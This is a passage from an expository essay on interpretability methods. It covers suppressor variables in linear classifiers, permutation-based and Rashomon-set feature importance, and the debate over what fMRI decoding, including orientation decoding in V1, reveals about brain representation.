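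The restriction caused a small loss of efficiency that stayed constant across training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately, and more of their computation passed through those concepts.

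For Steerling-8B, this answers part of the question about internal computation, because the concepts' contributions are real steps in producing the output rather than someone's later interpretation. But the layers before the concepts are an ordinary large network, and how they detect a concept is as hard to interpret as ever. The remainder also has no labels. The result doesn't carry over to other models. A conventional language model with the same benchmark scores might use quite different concepts, or nothing that corresponds to a human concept, and analyzing Steerling-8B would not show which.

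## Measuring which features matter, in one model and across many

Steerling-8B's score for each possible next token is a sum of visible contributions. A linear classifier is the simplest model of this kind. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Anyone can read the weights, but the features with the largest weights aren't necessarily the ones that matter. Even in the best possible classifier, the largest weight can belong to a feature that carries no information about the class on its own.

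### The largest weight on an uninformative channel

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels, which could be two electrodes on the scalp. The measurements in each class follow a normal distribution. Their averages are (1.5, 0) in one class and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so the classes differ on channel 1 but not on channel 2. Within each class, the noise has the covariance matrix

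$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the variances of the two channels. The −0.30 means that when noise pushes channel 1 up, channel 2 tends to go down.

When two normal distributions have the same covariance, the best possible rule is linear. Its weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages:

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)=\frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix}0.15&0.30\\0.30&1.02\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}7.1\\14.3\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

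Channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1, although its values have exactly the same distribution in both classes.

Channel 2 gets this weight because it can be used to cancel noise in channel 1. Within each class, the best linear guess of the noise in channel 1, given channel 2, is −0.30/0.15 = −2 times the value of channel 2. Subtracting that guess from channel 1 leaves $x_1+2x_2$, the optimal rule. The noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42, and accuracy rises from 93% with channel 1 alone to 99% with both. Channel 2 alone would give 50% accuracy.

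Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It carries no class information itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. For instance, one electrode might pick up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another the heartbeat alone. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A good model will use sex to correct the marker, and a doctor who sees the large weight on sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex.

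Conversely, a classifier can give zero weight to a channel that carries class information. Suppose the noise in two channels has variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the classes differ by 1 on the first channel and by 0.5 on the second. The formula then gives the second channel a weight of zero because the first channel makes it redundant. Haufe and colleagues therefore warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove harmless tissue and miss the tissue that matters.

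### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues call a classifier a backward model, because it goes from the measurements back to the signal. A forward model describes how the signal $s$ produces the measurements:

$$x=a\,s+\text{noise}.$$

The vector $a$ is the activation pattern, and it shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a linear classifier that extracts one signal, $\hat s=w^\top x$, they prove that the matching pattern is

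$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the measurements with both classes pooled. In the example, pooling adds $1.5^2=2.25$ to the variance of channel 1, so

$$\Sigma_x w=\begin{pmatrix}3.27&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.67\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of $x_1+2x_2$ is also 2.67, so the pattern is exactly (1, 0). Only channel 1 contains the signal.

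They also simulated 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. A signal related to the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. Across 100 data sets, the weights of an ordinary linear classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true map of the signal. Penalising large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, but the classifiers still put large weights on the upper right corner, where only the distractor appeared. The patterns computed from the same weights had correlations of at least 0.96 with the true map.

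The pattern is a better guide than the weights to where the signal is, but not a better description of the model. The optimal rule in the two-channel example does use channel 2, and removing that electrode would lower accuracy by six percentage points. For this type of classifier, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages, which a researcher could calculate without training a classifier.

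Patterns can also mislead about the data. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will include channels that reflect only the other. The formula assumes a linear relationship, so if the label depends only on whether two coin tosses differ, a linear pattern would miss both tosses, because neither covaries with the label. The same cautions apply to the weights of probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity.

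### How often this misleads

Suppressors do not always do much damage. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, started from five minutes of resting brain activity, recorded with electrodes inside the skull of one epilepsy patient. They divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to one condition, in channels they chose from the 38 usable ones. They could then check whether the classifiers gave those channels large weights. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels that had it.

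Channels without the signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak, and even then they seldom reached the top ten. Testing each channel separately produced false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda point out that Haufe and colleagues' examples had weak signals compared with the noise, which probably explains much of the difference.

This is reasonable evidence that researchers can sometimes trust a weight map, but it comes from one patient and one kind of recording. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a blend of many brain sources, which gives suppressors more opportunity to improve classification. Researchers also can't easily tell whether a real study has a strong signal, since the true signal is unknown.

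Wilming and colleagues tested a wider range of explanation methods, which score how much each feature matters to a model. They generated 64-pixel images with the same corner layout as Haufe and colleagues' simulation, and trained linear classifiers that became almost perfectly accurate as the signal grew stronger. They counted a pixel as important only if its value was statistically related to the class. They calculated how often a method scored a randomly chosen important pixel above a randomly chosen unimportant one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

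Activation patterns and three related methods came close to 100% at the strongest signal. Shuffling methods and LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, stayed around 60%. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal. A follow-up, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), derived formulas for the two-feature case and confirmed that several methods give a suppressor some importance, while others, including activation patterns, give it exactly zero.

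These results depend on what "important" means. A shuffling method that gives a suppressor a high score fails Wilming and colleagues' test, even though it correctly shows that the model uses the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues accept that this can be useful for finding faults in a model, but they object to treating the score as evidence about the disease or the brain. The tests used only linear data with normally distributed noise, so they don't show how large the problem is for complex models of real images.

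### Shuffling a feature

Shuffling measures reliance directly. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as

$$MR(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}.$$

Here $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary expected loss, and $e_{\text{switch}}$ is its expected loss when each case receives the feature's value from another randomly chosen case. The feature keeps its overall distribution but is no longer connected to the label or the other features. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss. Reliance can also be measured as the difference between the two losses, which is easier to interpret for accuracy. Breiman used a single random shuffle for the same purpose, while Fisher and colleagues average over all possible pairs of cases.

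The three rules from the two-cue example all score 70%. Shuffling cue 1 makes it match the label only half the time. Rule A, which answers with cue 1, then falls to 50%, while rule B, which answers with cue 2, stays at 70%. Rule C, which tosses a coin when the cues differ, falls to 60%. Both cues are right in 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of cases, and the coin is right in half of the 50% where they differ, which adds 25%.

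| Rule | Accuracy after shuffling cue 1 | Points lost | Ratio of losses | Points lost after shuffling cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20 | 1.67 | 0 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 1.00 | 20 |
| C | 60% | 10 | 1.33 | 10 |

Shuffling therefore distinguishes three models that we could not tell apart by accuracy. It requires access to the model, because someone has to run the altered cases through it and record the outputs.

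For a linear model with squared-error loss, Fisher and colleagues derive a formula that also explains the result for suppressors. If $\beta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$, shuffling that feature raises the loss by

$$2\beta_j\Big[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,X_j)-\sum_{k\ne j}\beta_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_k,X_j)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the feature's own relation to the label, which is zero for channel 2 in Haufe and colleagues' example. The total is still positive because of the second term, since both weights are positive and the covariance between the channels is negative. Shuffling channel 2 cuts the optimal rule's accuracy from 99% to 88%, entirely because the rule can no longer cancel the noise.

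That 88% is worse than the 93% achievable without measuring channel 2, because the model still doubles the shuffled values and adds them in, so they contribute noise. Removing a feature and retraining instead measures how well the learning procedure could do without it. In the two-cue example, retraining without cue 1 gives rule B without losing accuracy. Removing cue 2 doesn't reduce accuracy either, so neither cue would seem to matter.

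Shuffling can also create cases that could never occur, such as a two-year-old with the height of an adult. The model's answers to such cases reveal little about its normal behaviour. Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version that swaps a feature's values only between cases that match on all the other features. It measures how much the model relies on information that the other features don't contain. When cue 1 is swapped only between cases with the same cue 2, rule A loses 16.8 points instead of 20, because cue 2 already contains a little of cue 1's information about the label.

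Conditional shuffling can miss features that the model relies on. If a data set contains the same measurement twice, shuffling one copy among cases that match on the other changes nothing, so each copy gets a reliance of zero even if the model would be useless if both were removed. Matching cases are also rare when there are many features, so the researcher has to estimate how the features depend on one another. Suppressors remain a problem because channel 2 carries information about the class once channel 1 is known.

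### The range across all good models

A reliance figure describes one model, and another analyst may have an equally accurate model with a very different figure. Fisher and colleagues' answer is model class reliance, the smallest and largest reliance on a feature among all models in the Rashomon set:

$$\Big[\min_{f\in R(\varepsilon)}MR(f),\ \max_{f\in R(\varepsilon)}MR(f)\Big].$$

If the largest value is low, no good model in the function class depends much on the feature, and analysts can stop collecting it with little loss of accuracy. If the smallest value is high, every good model in the class depends heavily on it. The range depends on the function class and the tolerance, but not on the learning procedure.

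Among the 70% rules in the two-cue example, reliance on cue 1 ranges from 0 points for rule B to 20 for rule A, and reliance on cue 2 also ranges from 0 to 20. These ranges correctly show how little accuracy reveals about reliance on each cue, but they omit how the two reliances are related. A rule that follows cue 1 in a share $p$ of the disagreements loses $20p$ points when cue 1 is shuffled and $20(1-p)$ when cue 2 is shuffled, so the two losses always add up to 20. A good model can therefore do without either cue but not both. An analyst has to plot the two losses together for each model to see this.

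Finding the extremes requires searching the whole set. Fisher and colleagues give efficient methods for linear models and some flexible regression models, but they describe the problem as unsolved for neural networks. Their mathematical guarantees for small samples are too loose to be practical, so they use resampling to estimate uncertainty.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending whose formula is secret. They considered all the models in a flexible class that could predict the tool's scores fairly accurately, and calculated how much any of them could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS. That is weaker than assuming that one of them has the right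 formula, but nobody can check it without seeing how the tool works.

A feature can have high minimum importance across all good models and still be unrelated to the class on its own. In Haufe and colleagues' example, a rule can choose the class by whether $x_1+kx_2$ is above zero. Only rules with $k$ between about 1.1 and 2.9 come within one percentage point of the best accuracy, and shuffling channel 2 lowers their accuracy by 7 to 14 points. Every good model of this form therefore relies on channel 2, although channel 2 alone is unrelated to the class. Surveying all good models keeps the result from depending on which one an analyst picked, but a suppressor such as channel 2 still ranks as important because it improves prediction.

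A range also does not show how many models lie at each level of importance, so one unusual model at the edge counts as much as thousands in the middle. The Rashomon importance distribution, which Donnelly, Katta, Rudin and Browne introduced in 2023, gives the share of good models for which a feature has each level of importance. The method repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data and averages the shares, so the result depends less on chance variation in one sample. In the two-cue example, one of the four deterministic rules that score 70% relies on cue 1 for 0 points, two rely on it for 10 and one for 20.

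Those shares depend on how the analyst counts models, so they should not be read as probabilities that the real process works in a given way. If a program could write rule A as two different trees and listed both, the share at 20 points would rise from a quarter to two fifths with no change in the data.

### Features that nobody recorded

All of these methods use only the recorded features, and leaving a feature out can change how important the others appear. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) show this with the FICO loan data in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. When their models had only the percentage of an applicant's accounts with a balance, that feature appeared clearly important for predicting default. Once they added other features, its importance was no longer distinguishable from zero.

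Their method, UNIVERSE, gives bounds on the importance that a feature would have in the true relationship, including the unrecorded features. It works in three steps:

1. Imagine fixing the unrecorded features at some value, such as a particular income. The true relationship then becomes a rule that uses only the recorded features. Each possible value gives one such sub-model.
2. Assume that every sub-model belongs to the function class and that its average loss on the whole data set is at most some number $\varepsilon_{\text{unobs}}$. All the sub-models then lie in the set of models whose loss is no higher than that.
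3. Find the lowest and highest importance in that set, and widen the range to allow for error.

Part of the widening accounts for the limited sample. With zero-one loss, the researchers raise the loss limit by $\sqrt{\ln(C/\delta)/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, $C$ is an upper limit on the number of good models and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing one. For 10,000 cases, a limit of a million models and a 10% chance of missing one, the increase is 2.8 percentage points. They also allow for error in estimating each model's importance figure, for the penalty on complicated models, and for the possibility that the recorded features are distributed differently in different groups, such as rich and poor applicants.

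To test the method on data where the true importance was known, the researchers split each of four real data sets in half and replaced the labels in the two halves with the predictions of two decision trees that used different features. They then hid which half each case came from. The bounds contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. Without the corrections, they often did not. But the researchers gave the method the true values of $\varepsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ and of the difference between the hidden groups. In a real study, an analyst has to guess both and cannot confirm the guesses with any accuracy score on the recorded features.

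Donnelly and colleagues then studied the external risk estimate in the FICO data, a score that banks often have to pay for. It was important in every near-optimal decision tree, and the best tree was 71% accurate. But if an unrecorded feature could produce sub-models that were 68% accurate, the lower bound on the estimate's importance would fall to zero. They conclude that other features could easily replace it. That goes further than their calculation, which shows only that the data can't rule out such a feature.

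Which features matter also depends on the function class. The finding that every good model needs the outside estimate is about small decision trees, but the two-layer additive model that Rudin and colleagues trained on the same data hardly used it.

### Rankings on which all good models agree

Analysts often rank features by averaging their importance over several models. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, argue that averaging hides disagreement. They created data in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, played symmetrical roles, and trained five neural networks that all predicted well. They explained one prediction with SHAP, which divides the gap between that prediction and the average prediction among the features. Four networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$ and one did the reverse. The averages therefore put $x_2$ first, although the true relationship gives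 no reason to rank it higher and the network that disagreed was the second most accurate of the five.

Laberge and colleagues instead keep a statement only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set. For these five networks, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each rank above $x_3$ but are not ranked against each other. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. For rules A and B, the method would correctly leave the two cues unranked.

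When there are infinitely many good models, they can't be checked one by one. For linear and additive models with squared-error loss, however, the weights of the good models fill an ellipsoid around the best weights, and a formula gives the highest and lowest value of any attribution inside it. If feature $j$ is no more important than feature $i$ even in the good model where $j$'s importance is highest relative to $i$'s, then $i$ matters at least as much as $j$ in every good model. Laberge and colleagues also provide methods for random forests and for one type of flexible regression.

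The researchers tried this on the sale prices of 1,446 houses. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, the good models' predictions ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. In all of these models, the main reasons for the low prediction were the low quality of the building and its very small first floor. The lack of a garage also clearly lowered the predicted price in the single best model, but the direction of its effect varied among the good models, so the researchers left it out of the ranking.

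The number of surviving statements depends on the tolerance. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting how many statements survive at each tolerance and choosing a point where the curve bends, which in the housing study meant allowing an extra $200 of error. This is a sensible compromise, but the analyst still partly decides how much agreement there will be. They also removed one feature from each highly correlated pair before training, because they expected good models to rely on different ones otherwise. The agreement they found is therefore partly a result of that choice, and they would probably have found less if they had kept all the features.

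Feature rankings can also agree across models and still be misleading. If every accurate network for classifying skin lesions relies on ink marks, ink will rank as the most important feature in all of them.

### Importance for prediction and causes in the world

Shuffling intervenes on the model's input, not on the patients. The two-cue data can be the same whether the illness causes both cues or cue 1 causes the illness. Every reliance figure, range and ranking is then the same too, so none of them can show whether removing cue 1 at its source would prevent any illness.

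Fisher and colleagues prove that reliance does have a causal meaning under strong conditions. The feature must be a treatment that people either received or did not, the loss must be squared error, and the model must be the true average outcome for each combination of treatment and recorded characteristics. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got the treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it, and everyone must have had some chance of either. If the treatment also has the same effect $\tau$ on everybody, their formula reduces to

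$$MR=1+\frac{2\tau^2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ is the variance of the treatment (1 if received, 0 if not) and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance in outcomes that the treatment and the recorded characteristics leave unexplained.

Even then, reliance is a poor measure of how well a treatment works, because it also depends on what share of patients received it. Suppose $\tau=\sigma$. If half the patients took the drug, the variance of treatment is 0.25 and the ratio is 1.5. If only 1% took it, the variance is about 0.01 and the ratio is 1.02, although the drug is just as effective. The formula also squares the effect, so a drug that harms everyone gets the same reliance as one that helps everyone by the same amount.

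## What successful brain decoding shows

Shuffling a feature shows whether a classifier relies on it, but brain researchers usually train classifiers to find out what the brain uses. A classifier that can tell from someone's brain activity which of two pictures they are looking at may be using a difference that the rest of the brain ignores. Researchers have argued since 2005 about what classifiers use even when the pictures are only patches of parallel stripes.

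### From a brain scan to an accuracy

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. The scanner produces one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue usually two or three millimetres wide. Older analyses average the voxels in a region and compare the region's overall response between conditions. Multivariate pattern analysis, or decoding, keeps the voxels separate. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, divide it into three steps:

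1. Record brain activity while a person sees each of two kinds of picture many times.
2. Choose the voxels to analyse, such as all those in one visual area.
3. Treat the activity on each trial as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. Train a classifier, usually a linear one, to separate the two kinds of point, and measure its accuracy on test trials.

Decoding can find information that averaging hides. Researchers had described a small region, the fusiform face area, as a specialised module for faces. In 2001 James Haxby and his colleagues excluded that region from their analysis and could still tell from activity in the surrounding visual areas when people were looking at faces.

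### The decoder's dictum

Many researchers also take the ability to decode information from a pattern of brain activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the decoder's dictum. They argue that it is false even on a fairly undemanding notion of representation, on which a brain state represents something if it carries information about it and plays its role in the brain because of that information.

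They reconstruct the case for it from four premises:

1. Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about the conditions.
2. If the brain stores information in the joint activity of many neurons, there must be some way to decode it, because the brain has to do so itself.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier is similar enough to the brain's own way of reading its activity to stand in for it.

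Premise 4 connects the researcher's classifier to the brain. We can picture a neuron as adding up its inputs, weighting some more than others, and responding if the total is large enough. A linear classifier does much the same. If the classifier can extract the information from a pattern of brain activity, a neuron that receives the same activity could presumably extract it too.

Ritchie and colleagues argue against this premise by extending a worry that neuroscientists already have about non-linear classifiers. A powerful enough non-linear classifier could extract almost anything. The signals leaving the eye, for example, contain all the information that vision can use, but not in a format that a later neuron could easily read. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers, which are considered safer because they are simpler, are "informationally greedy" too. Training finds whatever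 weighted sum of voxels separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses those differences.

Most neurons in the visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, but fewer than half do in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Yet when Seymour, Clifford and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI in 2009, they reached 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. Later work found that voxels in V1 and neighbouring areas, but not in V5/MT+, have a bias in how they respond to different directions, which seems to explain the gap. Decoding accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which area specialises in motion.

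Successful decoding is some evidence that a brain area represents a property, but the dictum that it is strong evidence is still false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers can decode a property from 90% of the areas that represent it and from 60% of those that don't. A success then multiplies the odds that an area represents the property by only 1.5. Ritchie and colleagues similarly accept that decoding can support a claim about representation when it agrees with other findings.

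### Three defences of the dictum

Ritchie and colleagues quote leading experiments and reviews that rely on the dictum, many of them by the people who developed the methods. In 2013, for instance, Kriegeskorte and Kievit defined a property as explicitly represented if a linear combination of neurons' activity is enough to read it out. The quotations show that the inference is common in influential work, but not how common it is overall. Ritchie and colleagues also describe studies that avoid this inference, such as those that use decoding only to show that attention or expectation changes activity in V1.

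Another defence limits the dictum to areas with very high accuracy. The motion results count against this, because the less specialised area had the higher accuracy. If high accuracy is evidence for representation, failure should presumably be evidence against it, but failures can mislead badly. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in macaques. Neurons in the front part of the monkeys' face-processing system strongly distinguished individual faces, but the researchers could not decode a face's identity from fMRI of the same region.

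A more promising defence requires decoding to predict behaviour. In 2007 Williams, Dang and Kanwisher asked people in a scanner to judge shapes. The researchers could decode the shape category from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but from a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, only when the answer was correct. This suggests that only the information in the later area guided the answers.

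Ritchie and colleagues think that predicting behaviour from an area's activity is useful evidence, but not enough to show what that activity represents. The activity can predict behaviour because it is correlated with activity elsewhere that the brain uses, or the information may need several more stages of processing before anything can act on it. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone sees a visual illusion, but that doesn't show that V1 represents the illusion.

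### Distance from the boundary and reaction time

Their own proposal is to test whether the arrangement of activity patterns predicts behaviour through a psychological model of how people decide. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and cut-off $c$, the distance of a pattern $x$ from the decision boundary is

$$d(x)=\frac{|w^\top x-c|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which side of its boundary each brain pattern falls, but a pattern's distance from the boundary also shows how clear the case was. In signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual decisions, an observer compares noisy internal evidence with a criterion. A natural extension is that people decide faster when the evidence is further from the criterion. If the classifier's boundary resembles the observer's criterion, people should react faster to pictures whose patterns are further from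 the boundary.

Thomas Carlson and Ritchie found this in two sets of experiments on categorising objects, one using fMRI and the other using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In a related approach, researchers ask people how similar pictures look and compare their judgements with the similarity of the brain patterns. In one such study of animals and objects, the brain patterns that best matched people's judgements seemed to form a continuum from less to more animate, with no sharp division between living and non-living things.

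This is a harder test than accuracy, because a classifier could get every answer right and still put the cases in the wrong order of difficulty. Ritchie and colleagues say it is implausible that information so closely linked to behaviour is in an unusable format. But they don't think the existing results settle what any area represents.

The test can still mislead. A clear photograph of a dog may produce both a strong pattern in many areas and a quick answer. Distance in an area that the decision doesn't use could then predict reaction time, only because both depend on the picture's clarity. Researchers can reduce this risk by using equally clear pictures and by comparing areas.

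### Predicting one code from another

An encoding model works in the opposite direction from a decoder, predicting the activity of each voxel from features of the stimulus. It can then identify a stimulus that was not in its training data by finding the candidate whose predicted activity is closest to the observed activity. Success at this does not establish that the brain area encodes the features in the model.

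A simulation demonstrates the problem, using the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999 as stimuli. The 17 binary digits of each number represented 17 voxels, and its five decimal digits were the features. A linear regression, fitted to 90% of the numbers, predicted the binary digits from the decimal ones. For each of the remaining 10,000 numbers, the predicted binary pattern was compared with all 10,000 true ones. On average, the correct pattern ranked above about 70% of the candidates, compared with 50% for guessing.

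The simulated voxels contained no decimal digits. The model succeeded because the two codes are systematically related. The leading binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so the leading decimal digit determines the leading binary digit unless the decimal digit is 6. In this case, comparing the model with one that used binary features would reveal the mistake, because the binary model would predict every pattern perfectly.

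For colours, even a comparison may not help. Suppose a voxel's response is three times the amount of red light plus the amount of green, or $3R+G$. One researcher describes colours by $R$ and $G$, and another by their sum and difference. Because

$$3R+G=2(R+G)+(R-G),$$

both researchers can predict the response exactly. A penalty on large weights need not break the tie. If the second researcher divides both features by $\sqrt2$, the weights become $2\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$. Their squares add up to 10, the same as for the first researcher's weights of 3 and 1. No amount of fMRI data could show from the models' errors which description the brain uses, or whether it uses either.

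In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) call the general version of this mistake the "feature fallacy". Infinitely many sets of features can make the same predictions, even with a penalty on the weights. A good fit is evidence for the set of responses a model predicts, not for the particular features the researcher chose to describe them.

### What decoding can test

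Kriegeskorte and Douglas nevertheless think decoding is important because it can show whether a brain area contains a particular kind of information. A simple classifier also gives clues about its format. They stress that the meaning of a successful result depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. The table adapts their example of cats and dogs.

| Training data | Test data | What success supports |
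|---|---|---|
| Responses to one photo of a cat and one of a dog | New responses to the same two photos | The area contains some information that distinguishes these images |
| Responses to many cats and dogs | Responses to other cats and dogs | Some information in the area generalises across cats and dogs, and a linear rule can partly read it |
| Responses to natural photos | Responses to artificial images with only a few features, such as the ears | The area responds to at least some of those features |
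| Responses to pictures that people see | Responses to pictures that people imagine | Seeing and imagining produce partly similar patterns |

The test in the first row would probably succeed in the retina, so passing it reveals almost nothing about how a brain area works. Training on more photos doesn't help if the researcher tests on the same ones, because the classifier has enough weights to learn each photo separately. Even the test in the second row can be confounded. If most of the dogs are outdoors and most of the cats indoors, a classifier could recognise new dogs from the grass.

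According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a linear classifier's success means that a later neuron could read out the information if it received input from enough of the pattern. Ritchie and colleagues argue that decoding does not even show that the brain could use the information. The disagreement matters less for recordings of individual neurons than for fMRI, because neurons receive signals from other neurons, whereas an fMRI classifier receives measurements of blood oxygen, and nothing in the brain reads those measurements. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* makes a similar distinction between information available to the experimenter and information available to other parts of the cortex.

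Kriegeskorte and Douglas also accept much of the criticism. They write that decoding "reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". Most decoders work backwards from brain activity to the stimulus, while the brain works forwards from the stimulus to behaviour. A decoder that predicts people's responses, including their errors and reaction times, also works forwards, and researchers can treat it as a rough model of the brain's computation. But they still have to compare it with other models, because even a bad model can predict some of the variation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "single-model-significance fallacy" for treating one model's better-than-chance predictions as evidence that the model is right.

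### Stripes in V1

In 2005 two pairs of researchers, Yukiyasu Kamitani with Frank Tong and John-Dylan Haynes with Geraint Rees, used fMRI of V1 to decode the orientation of a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes. Neurons in V1 respond to lines and edges of particular orientations, and neurons with the same preference sit together in columns less than a millimetre wide. A typical voxel includes columns for every orientation, so it might be expected to respond equally to all of them. De Lange and Ekman (2018), in *Framing orientation selectivity*, recall that the decoding results caused excitement and some scepticism, because nobody knew how such coarse measurements could contain the information.

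The work became famous for the explanation that voxels sample the columns unevenly. One voxel might happen to include slightly more columns for horizontal lines, and its neighbour slightly more for vertical ones. A classifier could combine many of these small biases. If this explanation were right, researchers could use fMRI to study codes much finer than a voxel, and not only in vision.

Another explanation does not require such fine detail. V1 contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring voxels respond to neighbouring places. Suppose voxels respond slightly more to radial lines, which point towards the place where the person is looking. A grating that tilts to the left is roughly radial in the upper left and lower right of the visual field, so the voxels for those two quarters respond more. When the grating tilts to the right, the voxels for the other two quarters respond more.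 The classifier can therefore distinguish the two tilts using only the difference in activity between quarters.

The information could also come from the edge of the stimulus. Experimenters usually show a grating inside a frame, such as a ring around the point where the person looks. The stripes meet the frame at different angles in different places, and the resulting activity depends on the orientation of the stripes. This pattern can look like a radial preference even if the voxels have no preference for any orientation.

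Each explanation predicts something different when the experimenter changes the stimulus or the scan. The predictions in the table assume that only one source is at work.

| Experiment | Uneven sampling of columns | Radial map in V1 | Edge of the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the orientation that each voxel prefers | Scattered preferences | A smooth radial map | A smooth map that depends on the frame |
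| Replace the gratings with two opposite spirals | Decoding works | Decoding fails | Decoding fails |
| Move the voxel grid by half a voxel between training and testing | Accuracy falls | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Change the frame from rings to wedges | Preferences stay the same | Preferences stay the same | Preferences turn by 90° |

### Maps and spirals

Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, did the first experiment in the table. They showed gratings at 16 orientations and found a smooth map of orientation preferences across V1, aligned with V1's map of the visual field. Most voxels preferred radial lines. They concluded that decoding depends on this coarse map. But they showed all the gratings in a ring, so their result fits the edge explanation just as well. They also had only four participants, three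 of whom were authors.

The spirals were a way to remove the radial bias. Each arm of a logarithmic spiral crosses every line from the centre at the same angle, in this case 45°. One spiral leans clockwise and the other anticlockwise, so the two are at right angles everywhere but equally far from radial. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, showed gratings and spirals to 18 people. They also cut each pair of stimuli into 36 tiles and swapped half between the two. This kept the orientations in each tile opposite but made the two stimuli look very similar overall.

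Alink and colleagues could decode all four pairs from V1. Accuracy was 77% for gratings, 69% for spirals, 64% for gratings with swapped tiles and 62% for spirals with swapped tiles. A radial map alone could not explain the success with spirals. It probably contributed to the gratings' higher accuracy, although the radial preference they measured changed the signal by only about 0.025%, compared with an overall response to the gratings of about 2%.

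They then removed the coarse part of the activity by subtracting the average of each small patch of V1. Accuracy hardly changed, which seemed to show that the information was in the fine detail. Accuracy was 76% to 88% for the five participants who moved their heads least, and 56% to 61% for the five who moved most, so differences in accuracy between people may partly reflect how much they moved.

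Freeman, David Heeger and Elisha Merriam replied in 2013 that other coarse biases could explain why the spirals could be decoded. In the diagonal parts of the visual field, one spiral is close to vertical and the other close to horizontal, so a general preference for vertical lines would distinguish them. According to *The basis of orientation decoding in human primary visual cortex*, they could predict decoding accuracy for the spirals from each voxel's place in the visual field and its coarse orientation preference. They also moved the scanner's slices by half a voxel, or 1 mm, between runs. This should have changed which columns each voxel sampled, but accuracy stayed the same.

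### Intermingled preferences

Alink's group later accepted that subtracting coarse patterns had been an inconclusive test. Some voxels contain more grey matter than others and so respond more strongly to the same neural activity, which can make a perfectly smooth preference in the brain look uneven in the scan. A weaker voxel should show a smaller preference for radial lines, but not a preference for the opposite orientation, so Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017) looked for opposite preferences in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*.

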